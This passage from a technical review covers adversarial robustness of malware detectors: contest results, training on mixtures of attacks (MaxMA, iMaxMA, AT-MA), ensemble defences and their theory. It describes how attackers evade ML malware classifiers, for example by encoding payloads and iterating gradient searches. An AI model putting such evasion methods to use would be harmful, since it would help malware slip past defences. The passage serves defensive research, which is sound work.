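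PEberus labels a file as malicious if any component flags it, so an attacker has to get past every component with the same file. The ensemble of Li and colleagues averages its networks' probabilities. If four networks give a program a 10% probability of being malicious and the fifth gives it 90%, the average is 26% and the program passes. Under PEberus's rule, the fifth network's result would be enough to flag it. *DeepTrust*, which won an Android contest in 2025, uses differently trained networks in sequence.

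Under this rule, the components' false alarms add up. The contest allowed a detector to flag at most 1% of benign programs. Five components that each flagged a different 0.2% would use up the whole allowance, so each component's false alarm rate has to be well below the system's limit. The cap also prevented teams from gaining robustness simply by flagging more programs.

PEberus took first place in the defenders' contest, ahead of the only other submitted detector. Some of its lead may be due to secrecy, because PEberus was known only to the team that built it, whereas every attacker could study the EMBER model on their own computer. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, who built the other submitted detector, also won the attackers' contest. They hid the malicious code in encoded form and, after changing the encoding once, evaded all three detectors, including PEberus.

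Quiring and colleagues report results only for the complete PEberus system, not for versions with a component removed, so it is unclear which part contributed most. The strict combination rule, the variety of the models and the memory of earlier files could each explain much of its success.

A year later, six detectors met the same limit on false alarms. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions evaded the best detector. That share is low partly because it counts every failed attempt. The leading attackers still got between 25 and 32 malware samples past all six detectors, and the winners, again Ceschin and Botacin, needed only 600 queries for 196 evasions.

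## Training one network against a mixture of attacks

Both winning contest teams combined several models, but neither trained its models on several attacks. Training on several attacks came to malware detection from image recognition, where researchers had already found that it only partly works.

### Two ways to train on several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one image classifier can withstand several kinds of change at once. In image research, the norms limit the size of the whole change, whereas in the malware studies they only shape each step of the attack. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel, but only slightly. An ℓ1 limit caps the total alteration, so the attacker can alter a few pixels strongly.

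The two researchers proposed two training strategies, both of which run every attack on each training image. The "max" strategy trains only on the altered image with the highest loss. The "average" strategy trains on all the altered images and averages their losses. With attacks $A_1,\dots,A_n$, a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with the label $y$, the inner maximization becomes

$$\max_{k} L\big(f(A_k(x)),y\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(f(A_k(x)),y\big).$$

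The "max" strategy prepares the classifier for an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each image. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The last column gives the share of images that the classifier gets right under both kinds of attack.

| Trained on | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
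| ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, "average" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, "max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on both attacks gave the best protection against an attacker who could choose either one. But the "max" network did about 5 points worse under ℓ∞ attacks than the network trained only on those, and about 4 points worse under ℓ1 attacks than the one trained only on ℓ1 attacks. Training also takes longer, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

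The results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were worse. Three specialist networks reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy under the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks they had trained on, while the "max" network withstood all three on only 52.4% of the images. This was partly due to gradient masking, in which the loss is so flat around an image that the gradient gives the attack no direction, although damaging changes exist. The network had learned to ignore small pixel values, and most pixels in these images are zero, so training had lowered the loss partly by making its own attacks fail. The network's accuracy was 75.7% under the ℓ2 form of PGD, but fell to 59.7% under an attack that uses no gradients.

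### Why one kind of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in a simple artificial problem, no classifier can do well against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features whose averages have the same sign as the label but only a tiny size, $\eta$. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts every feature by $2\eta$ can reverse the sign of all the weak features' averages but barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but has little effect if spread over the weak ones.

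Suppose an ℓ∞ attack alters a positive example so that its weak features look negative while its strong feature still looks positive. An ℓ1 attack on a negative example produces the same result. The classifier has to give both examples the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and on average it does no better than guessing.

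The proof applies only partly to malware detection, because the clash between attacks arises when attackers alter examples of both classes, and here they alter only malicious programs. For the same artificial problem, a malware detector could flag a program if either its strong feature or its weak features taken together looked malicious. It would then catch most malware under each attack, but it would also flag benign programs in which either signal happened to look malicious. The trade-off would then be between robustness to the attacks and false alarms, rather than between robustness to one attack and robustness to the other. An attacker who could make both changes to the same program would still evade this detector.

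Tramèr and Boneh tested an attack that rotated or shifted an image a little and then added some ℓ∞ noise, using only part of the budget for each. The accuracy of a "max" network trained on both kinds of change fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A network that withstands each attack separately may therefore still fail when an attacker combines them.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the "max" strategy would find the worst change if each attack solved its own search exactly. In practice, each attack searches only its own kind of change, and the results were unpredictable. On MNIST, accuracy under all attacks was 42.1% with "max" and 34.9% with "average", but on CIFAR10 it was 34.9% with "max" and 40.6% with "average". Maini and colleagues instead compared the ℓ1, ℓ2 and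 ℓ∞ moves at every step and kept the one with the highest loss, which raised accuracy to 58.4% on MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR10. SMA, the mixture used in *PAD*, applies the same stepwise choice to malware.

Later work on images has reduced the trade-off but not removed it. *RAMP* (2024) still lists the computation needed to run several attacks per image as a drawback of these defences. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) tested a network with several specialised parts on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The network classified 73.58% of the images correctly without an attack and withstood all three kinds of attack on 39.65%. In the same comparison, the stepwise method of Maini and colleagues withstood all three on 35.84%.

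Results on images may not hold for malware. Li and colleagues studied Windows detectors that adapt to new malware every month and concluded that adversarial training designed for attacks on images does not carry over.

### What a mixture of attacks is

Li and Li adapted the "max" strategy to malware in 2020. They describe an attack by its generative method $h$ and its manipulation set $\mathbf{M}_x$. The method is the search procedure, for example one form of PGD, and the set contains the changes that the attacker may make to the vector $x$. The method returns the altered vector $h(\mathbf{M}_x; x)$. A mixture of attacks combines $n$ methods with $m$ manipulation sets, so there are $n \times m$ ways to alter a program. Several sets make sense for Android because an attacker can add manifest entries, add code, hide text strings, or do all three.

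MaxMA, the simpler of their two strategies, works as follows:

1. Run every method with every manipulation set, each time starting from the original vector.
2. Compute the detector's loss for each of the $n \times m$ results.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss.

iMaxMA then takes the kept result as a new starting point and repeats the three steps. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, five in the experiments, or earlier if the loss changes by less than $10^{-9}$ from one round to the next.

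Both strategies used four forms of PGD: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and a version with steps from the Adam optimizer. In the following example, which uses invented loss values, the unaltered app has a loss of 0.05, so the detector gives it a 95% probability of being malicious. The app evades detection when that probability falls below 50%, which corresponds to a loss above 0.69.

| Round | Loss at the start | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Adam | Kept |
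|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.35 | ℓ1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.80 | ℓ∞ |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | ℓ1 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | none better |

MaxMA stops after the first round with the ℓ1 result. The detector still gives this version a 67% probability of being malicious, so the attack fails. iMaxMA continues from this version. The ℓ∞ search reached only 0.31 from the original app, but from the new starting point it reaches a different peak at 0.95. The probability drops to 39%, and the app evades the detector. A third round lowers it to 30%, and the attack stops after the fourth finds nothing better.

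iMaxMA is greedy because it follows up only the best result of each round. In the example, the Adam result of the first round might have led to a loss of 2.0 in the second, but the attack had already discarded it.

### The training objective of AT-MA

AT-MA is a single network that Li and Li trained with MaxMA as the inner maximization. For the network $\mathbf{F}$ with the parameters $\theta$, the objective is

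$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\mathbf{F}(x),y)+\max_{h,\,\mathbf{M}_x} L\big(\mathbf{F}(h(\mathbf{M}_x;x)),y\big)\Big].$$

Ordinary adversarial training has one search procedure inside the brackets. This method takes the maximum over the available procedures and manipulation sets, and only the result with the highest loss enters the training loss. In the first round of the example, training would use the ℓ1 version, with its loss of 0.40, and discard the other three. The "average" strategy would use all four, with an average loss of 0.32.

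The developer has to decide which manipulation sets to train on. Li and Li answer this with a theorem. If one set contains another, $\check{\mathbf{M}}_x\subseteq\hat{\mathbf{M}}_x$, then

$$L\big(\mathbf{F}(h(\check{\mathbf{M}}_x;x)),y\big)\;\le\;L\big(\mathbf{F}(h(\hat{\mathbf{M}}_x;x)),y\big).$$

Anything an attack can find in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the best result from the larger set is at least as good. The developer can therefore merge all the sets into one and skip the smaller ones.

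But the theorem requires a method that finds the true maximum, and no practical attack guarantees that. An attack might add one feature at a time, always choosing the one that raises the loss most, and stop when no addition helps. In this invented example the loss is 0.1 at the start and takes the following values after additions:

| Added features | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
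|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

If the attacker may add only A and C, the search adds A and then C, and reaches 2.0. If B is also allowed, the search starts with B because 0.5 is the best first step, then adds A and stops at 0.6, so the larger set leads to a weaker attack. Li and Li acknowledge the condition and report that the PGD attacks followed the theorem well in preliminary experiments.

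So they trained AT-MA on a single merged set, and its mixture consists of four methods that search the same box. In the image studies, by contrast, each attack has its own region. An exact search of the one box would make the mixture unnecessary, because no other method could find a higher loss. The case for AT-MA therefore rests on the hope that the four searches get stuck at different points in the box.

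### How Li and Li tested it

Besides the Drebin data, Li and Li used apps dated July to December 2017 from Androzoo, a repository of Android apps. They counted an app as malicious if at least five scanners on VirusTotal flagged it and as benign if none did, which left 15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign apps. They used 60% of the apps in each collection for training, 20% for choosing the final parameters and 20% for testing.

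AT-MA was compared with two other adversarially trained networks of the same design, with two hidden layers of 160 neurons. AT-rFGSM was trained on rFGSM, the ℓ∞ attack with random rounding that had done best in the 2018 Windows study, and AT-Adam was trained on PGD with the Adam optimizer. The comparison also included an undefended network and two ensembles, ADE-MA and dADE-MA.

The researchers then attacked 800 malicious test apps in 26 ways. Ten attacks follow gradients. Four do not, including mimicry and a salt-and-pepper attack, which flips features at random. Five are standard techniques for disguising code, three are mixtures, and four are transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the malware on other networks. The attacks ran longer in testing than in training:

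| Form of PGD | Steps in training | Maximum steps in testing |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 50 | 100 |
| ℓ2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ℓ∞ | 100 | 1,000 |
| Adam | 100 | 1,000 |

Training AT-MA took 350 attack steps per malicious app in every pass through the data, compared with 100 for each competing method. Over the 150 passes, that is 52,500 steps per app instead of 15,000.

### Results on the two collections

The table gives the share of attacked apps that each network still caught, in percent.

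| Attack | Drebin: AT-rFGSM | Drebin: AT-Adam | Drebin: AT-MA | Androzoo: AT-rFGSM | Androzoo: AT-Adam | Androzoo: AT-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.25 | 96.63 | 98.38 | 98.13 | 98.63 | 98.75 |
| Grosse | 58.50 | 63.63 | 92.00 | 39.00 | 26.00 | 92.25 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 41.50 | 49.00 | 90.13 | 37.88 | 26.00 | 89.88 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 96.00 | 89.38 | 96.00 | 74.00 | 82.25 | 76.50 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 48.75 | 74.13 | 72.38 | 97.75 | 78.25 | 52.38 |
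| PGD-Adam | 93.50 | 89.25 | 96.63 | 85.13 | 55.13 | 93.50 |
| GDKDE | 66.75 | 78.13 | 70.13 | 10.38 | 2.63 | 30.63 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 96.25 | 94.00 | 95.00 | 70.38 | 87.88 | 69.75 |
| Mimicry ×30 | 62.13 | 60.75 | 80.38 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 22.88 |
| MaxMA | 30.13 | 45.00 | 71.13 | 37.25 | 26.00 | 42.25 |
| iMaxMA | 22.75 | 15.00 | 65.13 | 36.00 | 25.75 | 29.75 |
| iMaxMA with GDKDE | 4.50 | 14.88 | 63.13 | 3.13 | 0.25 | 19.13 |

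Training on the mixture clearly worked on Drebin. Under PGD-ℓ1, AT-MA caught 90.13% of the malware, while AT-rFGSM caught 41.50% and AT-Adam 49.00%. AT-MA did about as well under the Grosse attack, which was not part of its training but, like PGD-ℓ1, changes few features. It caught at least 90.13% under 19 of the 26 attacks. That count slightly overstates the benefit of the training, because five of the 19 are the code disguises, under which even the undefended network caught more than 90%.

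The networks trained against a single attack did much worse against mixtures of attacks. AT-Adam caught 89.25% of the malware under its own training attack, 45.00% under MaxMA and about 15% under iMaxMA, which lets one search continue from another's result. AT-MA, which was trained against MaxMA, caught 71.13% under that attack and 65.13% under iMaxMA. The drop from training attack to iMaxMA was therefore 6 percentage points for AT-MA and about 74 for AT-Adam. Most of AT-MA's remaining weakness on Drebin already appears under MaxMA, where 29% of the malware evaded detection.

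AT-Adam did better than AT-MA under two of these attacks on Drebin, even though AT-MA was trained on four attacks. Of the 800 apps, AT-Adam was ahead by 64 under GDKDE and by 14 under PGD-ℓ∞. The lead of 14 could be chance, especially as there was only one network of each kind.

AT-MA did much worse on Androzoo. It still caught about 90% of malware under PGD-ℓ1, but only 29.75% under iMaxMA, where AT-rFGSM caught 36.00%. Under mimicry with 30 benign models, AT-MA caught only 22.88%, though this was at least eight times as much as either rival. Li and Li suspect that malicious and benign apps have more similar features in Androzoo, which would help an attacker who imitates benign apps.

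### Does training on four attacks weaken the defence against each one?

AT-MA fell far behind AT-rFGSM under PGD-ℓ∞ on Androzoo, where it caught 52.38% and AT-rFGSM caught 97.75%. AT-Adam also beat AT-MA under PGD-ℓ2 and the salt-and-pepper attack. Li and Li explain that AT-MA is trained to lower a loss over four attacks, so it is weaker against any one of them than a network trained mainly against that attack.

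This is plausible because MaxMA trains on only one altered version of each malicious app per pass. If that version usually comes from the ℓ1 search, the network seldom trains on what the ℓ∞ search finds. Li and Li do not report how often MaxMA chose each search's result, so the explanation is untested. It also does not cover every case, since AT-Adam had not trained on PGD-ℓ2 or random flips either.

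AT-rFGSM's 97.75% against PGD-ℓ∞ also overstates its robustness. The four PGD attacks search the same box, and PGD-ℓ1 got about 62% of the malware past AT-rFGSM, so the box contained vectors that evade the network for most of these apps. PGD-ℓ∞ ran for up to 1,000 steps and found almost none of them. The high score therefore reflects a failed search, much as happened with gradient masking on MNIST, and an attacker would use PGD-ℓ1 instead. MaxMA makes this choice automatically, and against it AT-MA scored 42.25% and AT-rFGSM 37.25%.

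This does not excuse AT-MA's 52.38%, however. PGD-ℓ∞ was one of its four training attacks, and it got nearly half of the malware through.

### More steps in testing than in training

Li and Li's second explanation is that the ℓ∞ search was too weak during training to produce useful examples. The step counts support this, because with a step size of 0.01, a feature that starts at 0 needs more than 50 steps in the same direction before it rounds to 1. The search had 100 steps in training, so if the gradient changed sign halfway, the feature ended up where it had begun. In testing it had 1,000 steps, so it could change direction and still have enough steps left to change the feature.

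AT-rFGSM's result on Drebin fits this explanation. It was trained on an ℓ∞ attack with 100 steps and caught only 48.75% under the ℓ∞ attack with 1,000 steps. The two attacks also round differently, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. On Androzoo, AT-rFGSM caught 97.75% under the same 1,000-step attack, which shows that more steps do not always help the attacker.

iMaxMA widens the difference further. If every round uses all four attacks at their full test settings, five rounds come to as many as 15,500 steps per app, against 350 in one pass of AT-MA's training. Li and colleagues, in *PAD*, likewise point to the larger number of iterations when they note that the 2020 model remains vulnerable to the iterative mixture.

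Testing with more steps than training is sound practice, because real attackers do not stop at the developer's limit. But it means that the table mixes failures against attacks that are new to the network with failures against familiar attacks that ran for longer. Training AT-MA with more steps, or with iMaxMA, would have helped to separate the two, although five rounds would have required up to five times as much computation for the attack part of training.

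Training can cover more of the box by using more attack steps or more methods, but other ways may take less computation. *REPLICANT* compares detectors hardened with two attackers. One is a learned policy that chooses changes partly at random, producing varied malware, and the other optimizes the changes to each sample separately. Detectors trained on the policy's output withstood both attackers, which the paper attributes to the diversity of the training examples. If that holds more widely, the number of attack methods matters less than how different their results are. Four forms of PGD that all follow the same gradient may add less variety than their number suggests.

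### The cost in false alarms

AT-MA flagged many more benign apps than the undefended network. The figures below are for unattacked apps, with false alarms converted to a rate per 100,000 benign apps.

| Network | Drebin: false alarms | Drebin: malware missed (%) | Drebin: F1 (%) | Androzoo: false alarms | Androzoo: malware missed (%) | Androzoo: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 320 | 3.72 | 96.93 | 480 | 2.74 | 97.26 |
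| AT-rFGSM | 2,450 | 2.74 | 90.23 | 660 | 2.05 | 97.11 |
| AT-Adam | 1,450 | 3.27 | 93.22 | 960 | 1.61 | 96.51 |
| AT-MA | 3,660 | 1.59 | 87.18 | 2,130 | 1.32 | 93.60 |

On Drebin, the false-positive rate rose from 0.32% to 3.66%, or 3,340 more false alarms per 100,000 benign apps. Li and Li say this happens because the network classifies a larger part of the feature space as malicious after training on altered malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues gave much the same reason for Windows.

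The balance depends on how common malware is. Suppose an app store checks 100,000 benign apps and 1,000 malicious ones, none altered to evade detection. At the Drebin rates, AT-MA would catch 984 of the malicious apps, 21 more than the undefended network, but it would also raise 3,340 more false alarms. About a fifth of the apps flagged by AT-MA would be malicious, compared with about three quarters of those flagged by the undefended network.

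AT-MA also flagged more benign apps than AT-rFGSM or AT-Adam in both collections, which may explain part of its lead under attack. Li and Li did not adjust the networks to the same false-positive rate before comparing them. A difference of 2.2 points in false positives probably can't explain AT-MA's lead of about 41 points over AT-Adam under PGD-ℓ1 on Drebin, but its smaller leads are less certain. AT-MA's false-positive rates of 3.66% and 2.13% would also have exceeded the 1% limit for defenders in the 2020 Windows contest.

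## Training an ensemble against a mixture of attacks

Besides AT-MA, Li and Li trained two ensembles against MaxMA to see whether several networks together would withstand more attacks than a single network. ADE-MA combines the predictions of five networks into one. In dADE-MA, the networks also train on different attacks. Researchers working on images had already combined ensembles with adversarial training in several ways, under confusingly similar names.

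### Similar names for different methods

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) trained a single image classifier and used other networks only to supply training examples, so the method does not produce an ensemble despite its name. It was a response to gradient masking, in which a network lowers its training loss by making the attack fail. One network trained on a one-step attack misclassified 26.6% of images under that attack, but 64.8% if the attacker first took a small random step.

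Tramèr and colleagues therefore generated some of the training examples by attacking other networks with fixed parameters, so the network being trained could not weaken those examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this lowered one network's worst error under attacks prepared on networks it had not trained against from 34.5% to 27.0%. Its error under the white-box one-step attack rose from 21.4% to 26.0%, and it still failed against stronger white-box attacks. The method thus helps mainly against attackers without access to the network.

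A developer who wants an actual ensemble can harden each network separately and average the results, or treat the average as one large network and attack that during training. With $k$ networks that output the probabilities $p_i$, the inner maximization in the second case is

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(\tilde x),\;y\Big).$$

*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on the CIFAR10 photographs. The table gives accuracy after 500 steps of PGD.

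| Classifier | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| One undefended network | 4 |
| Two undefended networks | 2 |
| One hardened network | 44 |
| One hardened network of about twice the size | 47 |
| Two networks hardened separately | 47 |
| Two networks hardened together | 52 |

Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, since two undefended networks did no better than one. Adversarially training two networks together added 5 points over training each separately, with the same number of parameters. Adding more networks helped little. After 20 attack steps, four networks reached 53%, compared with 52% for two.

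The networks in a jointly hardened ensemble can be weak on their own. When Grefenstette and colleagues attacked the four members of their larger ensemble individually, accuracy ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%, compared with 49.7% for the whole ensemble. Without an attack, the weakest member classified 49.0% of the images correctly, compared with 87.6% for the ensemble. The researchers suggest that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, so its correct answers count for more in the average, but they did not test this.

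### Why weak defences may not add up

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combined defences for images, with full knowledge of each. Two consisted of parts designed to complement one another, and the attack succeeded against both on every test image. The third joined three separately developed detectors of manipulated images and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Evading all three detectors required an average change of 0.18 in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.11 for the unprotected classifier, and both changes are too small for a person to notice.

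The detectors tended to miss the same images. Of the images that He and colleagues made to evade Metzen's detector, 92% also evaded Feinman's and 51% evaded Gong's. Of those made to evade Gong's, 96% evaded Feinman's. Feinman's detector therefore added almost nothing to either of the others. But images made to evade Feinman's detector evaded each of the others only about a fifth of the time.

*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic, arguing that weak defences can complement each other if they are numerous and varied enough. He et al. combined only a few, so their experiments do not rule this out. But the experiments do show that the number of defences is a poor measure of robustness if the same manipulated input gets past most of them.

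### How ADE-MA combines its networks

ADE-MA follows the joint approach of Grefenstette and colleagues, with MaxMA as the attack. It averages logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $\mathbf{Z}_i(x)$ are the logits of network $i$, the output of an ensemble of $l$ networks is

$$\overline{\mathbf{F}}(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{l}w_i\,\mathbf{Z}_i(x)\Big),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{l}w_i=1.$$

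Logits are unbounded, so one very confident network can outweigh the others. Suppose four networks give an altered malicious app a 90% probability of being malicious, and the fifth gives it 0.01%. The average probability is 72%, which would be enough to catch the app. With equal weights, however, averaging the logits yields 48%, and the app evades detection. The same effect can help the defender if a single network confidently recognizes the malware.

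The training objective is the same as AT-MA's, except that the ensemble $\overline{\mathbf{F}}$ replaces the single network. The four PGD searches attack all five networks together. Each attack step needs a gradient through all five, so the attacks during training take roughly five times as much computation as in AT-MA.

Li and Li also learn the weights by gradient descent. They hold the networks' parameters fixed and repeat the step

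$$\mathbf{w}^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\mathbf{w}^{(t)}-\beta\,\nabla_{\mathbf{w}}J\big),$$

where $J$ is the training loss, $\beta$ here is the learning rate, and Proj finds the nearest weights that are not negative and add up to 1. With three networks, for example, a step might change the weights from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.5, −0.1). The projection then returns (0.55, 0.45, 0), and the third network loses its influence. Li and Li do not report the final weights, so it is unclear how much each of their five networks contributes.

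### The extra term in dADE-MA

An ensemble gains most when its members are accurate and make different mistakes. To encourage such differences, Li and Li added a separate loss for each network:

$$J_{\text{ens}}=J+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{l}J_i,\qquad J_i=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,L\big(\mathbf{F}_i(h^i(\mathbf{M}_x;x)),y\big).$$

The attack $h^i$ is different for each of four networks, so each learns from its own kind of altered malware. The fifth network's extra loss uses the unaltered training data to preserve accuracy on ordinary programs. The factor $\gamma$ weights these separate losses. Li and Li set it to 1 for Drebin and 0.1 for Androzoo after trying several values.

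The dADE-MA loss has no term that encourages its networks to disagree. Every network learns to label altered malware as malicious, although the examples differ. Some ensembles for images do include a direct measure of difference in their training loss. *Two is Better than One* (2025) describes one, called GAL, that compares the directions of the members' loss gradients. If those directions differ, a change that fools one member is less likely to fool another.

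### What the theorem proves

Li and Li support their ensembles with a theorem. It compares each network with an imaginary ideal network, whose logits are always right. Let $\eta_i$ be the difference between the ideal logits and those of network $i$ on an attacked program. The error of the network is the average of $\eta_i^2$ over the attacked programs, and the error of the ensemble is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i\eta_i\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2]+\sum_{i\ne j}w_iw_j\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_i\eta_j].$$

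The second sum shows how far the networks err in the same direction. Li and Li assume that it contains no negative terms, because all the networks learn similar tasks from the same data. (They write the assumption as a product of two averages, but the proof needs the average of the product, as shown here.) Leaving out the second sum can then only lower the total. The best choice of weights makes the first sum as small as possible, which gives

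$$\text{Error of the ensemble}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{l}\,\min_i\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2].$$

The theorem gives a lower bound on the ensemble's error. An ensemble of five can have at best a fifth of its best member's error, but the theorem does not rule out that the ensemble has more error than that member.

An ensemble of five networks with the same error $e$ and equal weights reaches the limit of $e/5$ if the networks' errors are uncorrelated, because the second sum is then zero and the first is $5\cdot e/25$. If the networks are identical, the ensemble's error is $e$, the same as a single network's. For a correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the ensemble's error is $e(1+4\rho)/5$.

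Li and Li measured how strongly the networks' logits were correlated on 800 attacked malicious apps from Drebin. Each correlation is an average over the ten pairs of networks. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to that average.

| Ensemble and attack | Average correlation | Ensemble error if all members have error $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set by the theorem | 0 | 0.20 $e$ |
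| ADE-MA, iMaxMA with GDKDE | 0.18 | 0.34 $e$ |
| dADE-MA, iMaxMA with GDKDE | 0.39 | 0.51 $e$ |
| ADE-MA, mimicry ×30 | 0.40 | 0.52 $e$ |
| dADE-MA, mimicry ×30 | 0.56 | 0.65 $e$ |
| Identical networks | 1 | 1.00 $e$ |

Under both attacks, the networks in the ensemble meant to be diverse were more alike than those in ADE-MA. This is less surprising given that the extra losses never rewarded disagreement. A few pairs in ADE-MA had a negative correlation, contrary to the theorem's assumption. The last column is only a rough guide, because the correlation between logits does not capture errors that all the networks share. If an attack lowers every network's score by the same amount, averaging does not remove the error, but the correlation stays the same.

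*A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) explains that the squared error of an averaging ensemble equals its members' average squared error minus a measure of their disagreement. The ensemble's squared error therefore cannot exceed that average, but it can be much larger than the best member's. Suppose one network is off by 1 and four others are off by 3, all in the same direction. With equal weights, the ensemble is off by 2.6, a squared error of 6.76, compared with 1 for the best network. Learned weights might favour that network, but they depend on the attacks used in training.

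Correlation alone does not explain the test results. Under iMaxMA with GDKDE, dADE-MA caught 51.00% of the malware and ADE-MA only 36.13%, although the members of dADE-MA were more strongly correlated. The separate losses may have made the individual networks more robust, by enough to outweigh the loss of diversity. Under mimicry ×30, ADE-MA did better, catching 83.00% compared with 77.75% for dADE-MA.

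Detectors with different designs may differ from each other more than five networks that read the same features. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) examined three kinds of Windows detector: one used raw bytes, one used extracted features, and one used a fingerprint of the file's parts. Malware altered to evade one of them often failed to evade the others. The paper suggests a majority vote but notes that an attacker could still target most of the detectors at once by making larger changes to the file.

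### The ensembles against the single network

The table gives the share of attacked apps that each defence caught, in percent.

| Attack | Drebin: AT-MA | Drebin: ADE-MA | Drebin: dADE-MA | Androzoo: AT-MA | Androzoo: ADE-MA | Androzoo: dADE-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.38 | 98.38 | 98.25 | 98.75 | 98.25 | 98.13 |
| Grosse | 92.00 | 88.25 | 89.88 | 92.25 | 89.25 | 89.38 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 90.13 | 85.25 | 89.75 | 89.88 | 88.38 | 88.50 |
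| PGD-ℓ2 | 96.00 | 94.50 | 96.50 | 76.50 | 95.63 | 96.38 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 72.38 | 81.75 | 84.50 | 52.38 | 92.13 | 88.13 |
| GDKDE | 70.13 | 76.13 | 71.13 | 30.63 | 54.50 | 50.88 |
| Mimicry ×30 | 80.38 | 83.00 | 77.75 | 22.88 | 48.88 | 46.25 |
| MaxMA | 71.13 | 71.00 | 79.63 | 42.25 | 83.88 | 82.75 |
| iMaxMA | 65.13 | 38.25 | 52.75 | 29.75 | 59.63 | 72.75 |
| iMaxMA with GDKDE | 63.13 | 36.13 | 51.00 | 19.13 | 36.50 | 30.13 |

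On Drebin, the ensembles did better than AT-MA under PGD-ℓ∞ but clearly worse under iMaxMA. ADE-MA caught 71.00% of the malware under MaxMA, the attack it had trained on, and 38.25% under iMaxMA, which repeats the MaxMA procedure. The gap was about 33 percentage points for ADE-MA and about 27 for dADE-MA, compared with 6 for AT-MA. Training a single network on the mixture had therefore nearly closed the gap, and combining networks widened it again.

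One possible reason is that a single search easily gets stuck on the combined loss surface of five networks, in training as well as in testing. iMaxMA can get unstuck by switching to another search. Li and Li did not test this explanation, but it is compatible with their results for different numbers of attack steps, in which ADE-MA tended to do better than AT-MA when gradient attacks took few steps and worse when they took many.

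On Androzoo, the ensembles were far more robust than AT-MA. Under iMaxMA, they caught 59.63% and 72.75% of the malware, while AT-MA caught 29.75%. They also largely fixed AT-MA's weakness under PGD-ℓ∞. Under mimicry ×30, they caught about twice as much malware as AT-MA but still missed more than half. With 800 test apps, these differences are too large to be explained by sampling chance, although Li and Li again trained only one model of each kind.

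The ensembles also did well against attackers without access to the defence. When Li and Li prepared malware on the other models with iMaxMA and GDKDE, AT-MA caught 85.55% of it on Androzoo, ADE-MA 93.93% and dADE-MA 97.15%. Against a combination of four code disguises, AT-MA caught 48.28%, ADE-MA 100% and dADE-MA 96.55%. These last percentages match a sample of only 29 apps, so they are much less precise than the others.

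### Do ensembles help when their members are already robust?

Li and Li conclude that an ensemble improves robustness if its members are robust enough, and that its value is uncertain if they are not. A majority vote illustrates this. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows that if members fail independently, the probability that the vote is wrong can fall exponentially as members are added. This works only if each member fails less than half the time. If an attack fools each of five independent members 20% of the time, it fools a majority about 6% of the time. If it fools each member 60% of the time, it fools a majority about 68% of the time.

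Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, make a similar assumption. They note that the theoretical reasons for the success of hardened ensembles were still unclear, and they prove that two networks can on average make fewer errors than one on hard examples. Their proof requires networks that already do tolerably well on those examples, for instance with an accuracy above 42.5%. The proof therefore supports the general idea but does not show that this idea explains the malware results.

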